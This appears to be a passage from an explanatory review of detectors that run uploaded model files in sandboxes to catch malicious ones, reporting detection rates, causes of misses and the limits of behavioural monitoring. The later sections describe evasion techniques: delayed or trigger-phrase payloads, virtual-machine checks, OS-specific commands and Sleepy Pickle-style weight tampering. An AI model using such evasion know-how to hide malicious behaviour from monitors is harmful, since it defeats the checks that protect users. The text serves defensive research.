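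The researchers then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It detected 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. It detected none among the 30,000 from ModelScope or the 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site, though at the Hugging Face rate there would have been about 12 and 4 respectively.

Static scanners caught fewer of the 41: ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the sample contains only models it had found. Many of the uploaders were evidently testing ways around scanners, since 31 of the 41 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names and 11 include ModelScan's name. Scanners would probably do better on ordinary malware.

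Ali and Case count two of the 41 as real malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026. The other imitated a small add-on for an existing model. While loading, it collected the machine's name, user details and environment variables and sent them to outside servers over the port that secure websites use. Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged this one.

The researchers kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, a slightly higher rate than before. Two were real malware. One of these, a fake language model, already had 126 downloads when ModelShield caught it within an hour of its upload.

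Excluding download time, ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of scans within 35.5 seconds. At that speed, one copy can check about 4,900 models a day, which makes it practical for a hub to run ModelShield after the quicker static scanners.

### Whether any miss was a classification error

Ali and Case say that none of the 37 misses was a classification failure, by which they mean that ModelShield never saw a malicious pattern of system calls and failed to flag it. The causes were as follows:

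| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload only printed a message | 16 |
| The payload needed a package that was not installed | 5 |
| The payload was for Windows | 4 |
| The payload wrote a file, such as `p0wn3d.txt`, in a place that holds nothing sensitive | 4 |
| The payload contained a programming mistake | 2 |
| The payload needed a file that was missing | 2 |
| The file compiled code without running it, opened a debugger, or only loaded an array | 3 |
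| The file had no payload, so its label was wrong | 1 |

Much of this supports the researchers. A model that prints a message does no harm, and ModelShield detected the five files with missing packages once the researchers had installed those packages. Counting only the files that could do real damage on a suitable machine as malicious reduces the total from 84 to about 56. ModelShield caught 47 (84%) of those at first and 52 (93%) with the extra packages.

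The claim is still overstated, because it depends on which actions the researchers chose to call malicious. ModelShield recorded four models writing files that no legitimate model would write, but did not flag them. RE-MOAT flagged all four, because its allowlist permits a PyTorch model to write only to certain temporary folders while loading. The written files were harmless demonstrations, but they proved that untrusted code had run. In total, RE-MOAT detected 59 of the malicious model files, at least seven more than ModelShield did even with the extra packages.

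Another result contradicts the claim more directly. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the recordings of 10,000 models that ModelShield had judged harmless, and GPT-5.5 found one that had run an operating-system command to create a file. ModelShield had recorded the command but had no pattern for it, so they added one, which brought the total to 195 patterns. That model is on the list of 41 detections.

ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners found on Hugging Face. Two of the others crashed the library before the payload ran. The third only read a sensitive file, which ModelShield did not count as an attack. Eight models are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, but the result suggests that the 41 were not all the malicious models in the sample.

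Users should judge a detector by the malicious files it misses, whatever the reason. By that measure, an alarm from ModelShield or RE-MOAT is strong evidence that a model is malicious, but the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### What watching cannot show

A detector can detect only what happens during the test. A payload looks harmless if it is set to run on a certain date, after a delay longer than the test, or only on a particular input. ModelShield, for example, gives a language model a made-up series of words, which is very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger phrase.

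What a test reveals also depends on the operating system. The reverse shell that Casey and colleagues found in nine models checked whether it was on Windows, then ran one of two sets of commands, so a test on Linux shows only the Linux commands. ModelShield and RE-MOAT run only on Linux and would miss a payload that acts only on Windows.

Malware can also check whether it is running in a virtual machine and avoid doing anything harmful if it is. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no published model that tried to evade monitoring this way, and RE-MOAT has no defence against it. Siddiq and colleagues, however, report that most of the malicious code they identified in hub repositories had signs of checks for virtual machines. Their search for malware patterns also matched many harmless files, so this is weak evidence of real attacks.

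Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on four models with more evasive payloads, including one that delayed its attack and one that checked for a virtual machine. DynaHug flagged all four. It could detect the virtual machine check because the check had to read extra files. But the test had only one example of each technique, and the researchers otherwise assume that attackers do not try to detect monitoring.

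Some attacks need no suspicious system calls. A payload like Sleepy Pickle can make a model give false answers by changing its weights in memory, which appears at the kernel level as ordinary calculation. A chat template that persuades the user to run a command is just as hard to detect by watching system calls, because the user starts the malware.

A model should stay isolated even after testing finds nothing malicious. It can usually run in the sandbox permanently, with the user's own program passing it inputs and reading its answers. A payload that activates months later would then have no keys to steal and no network to send them over.
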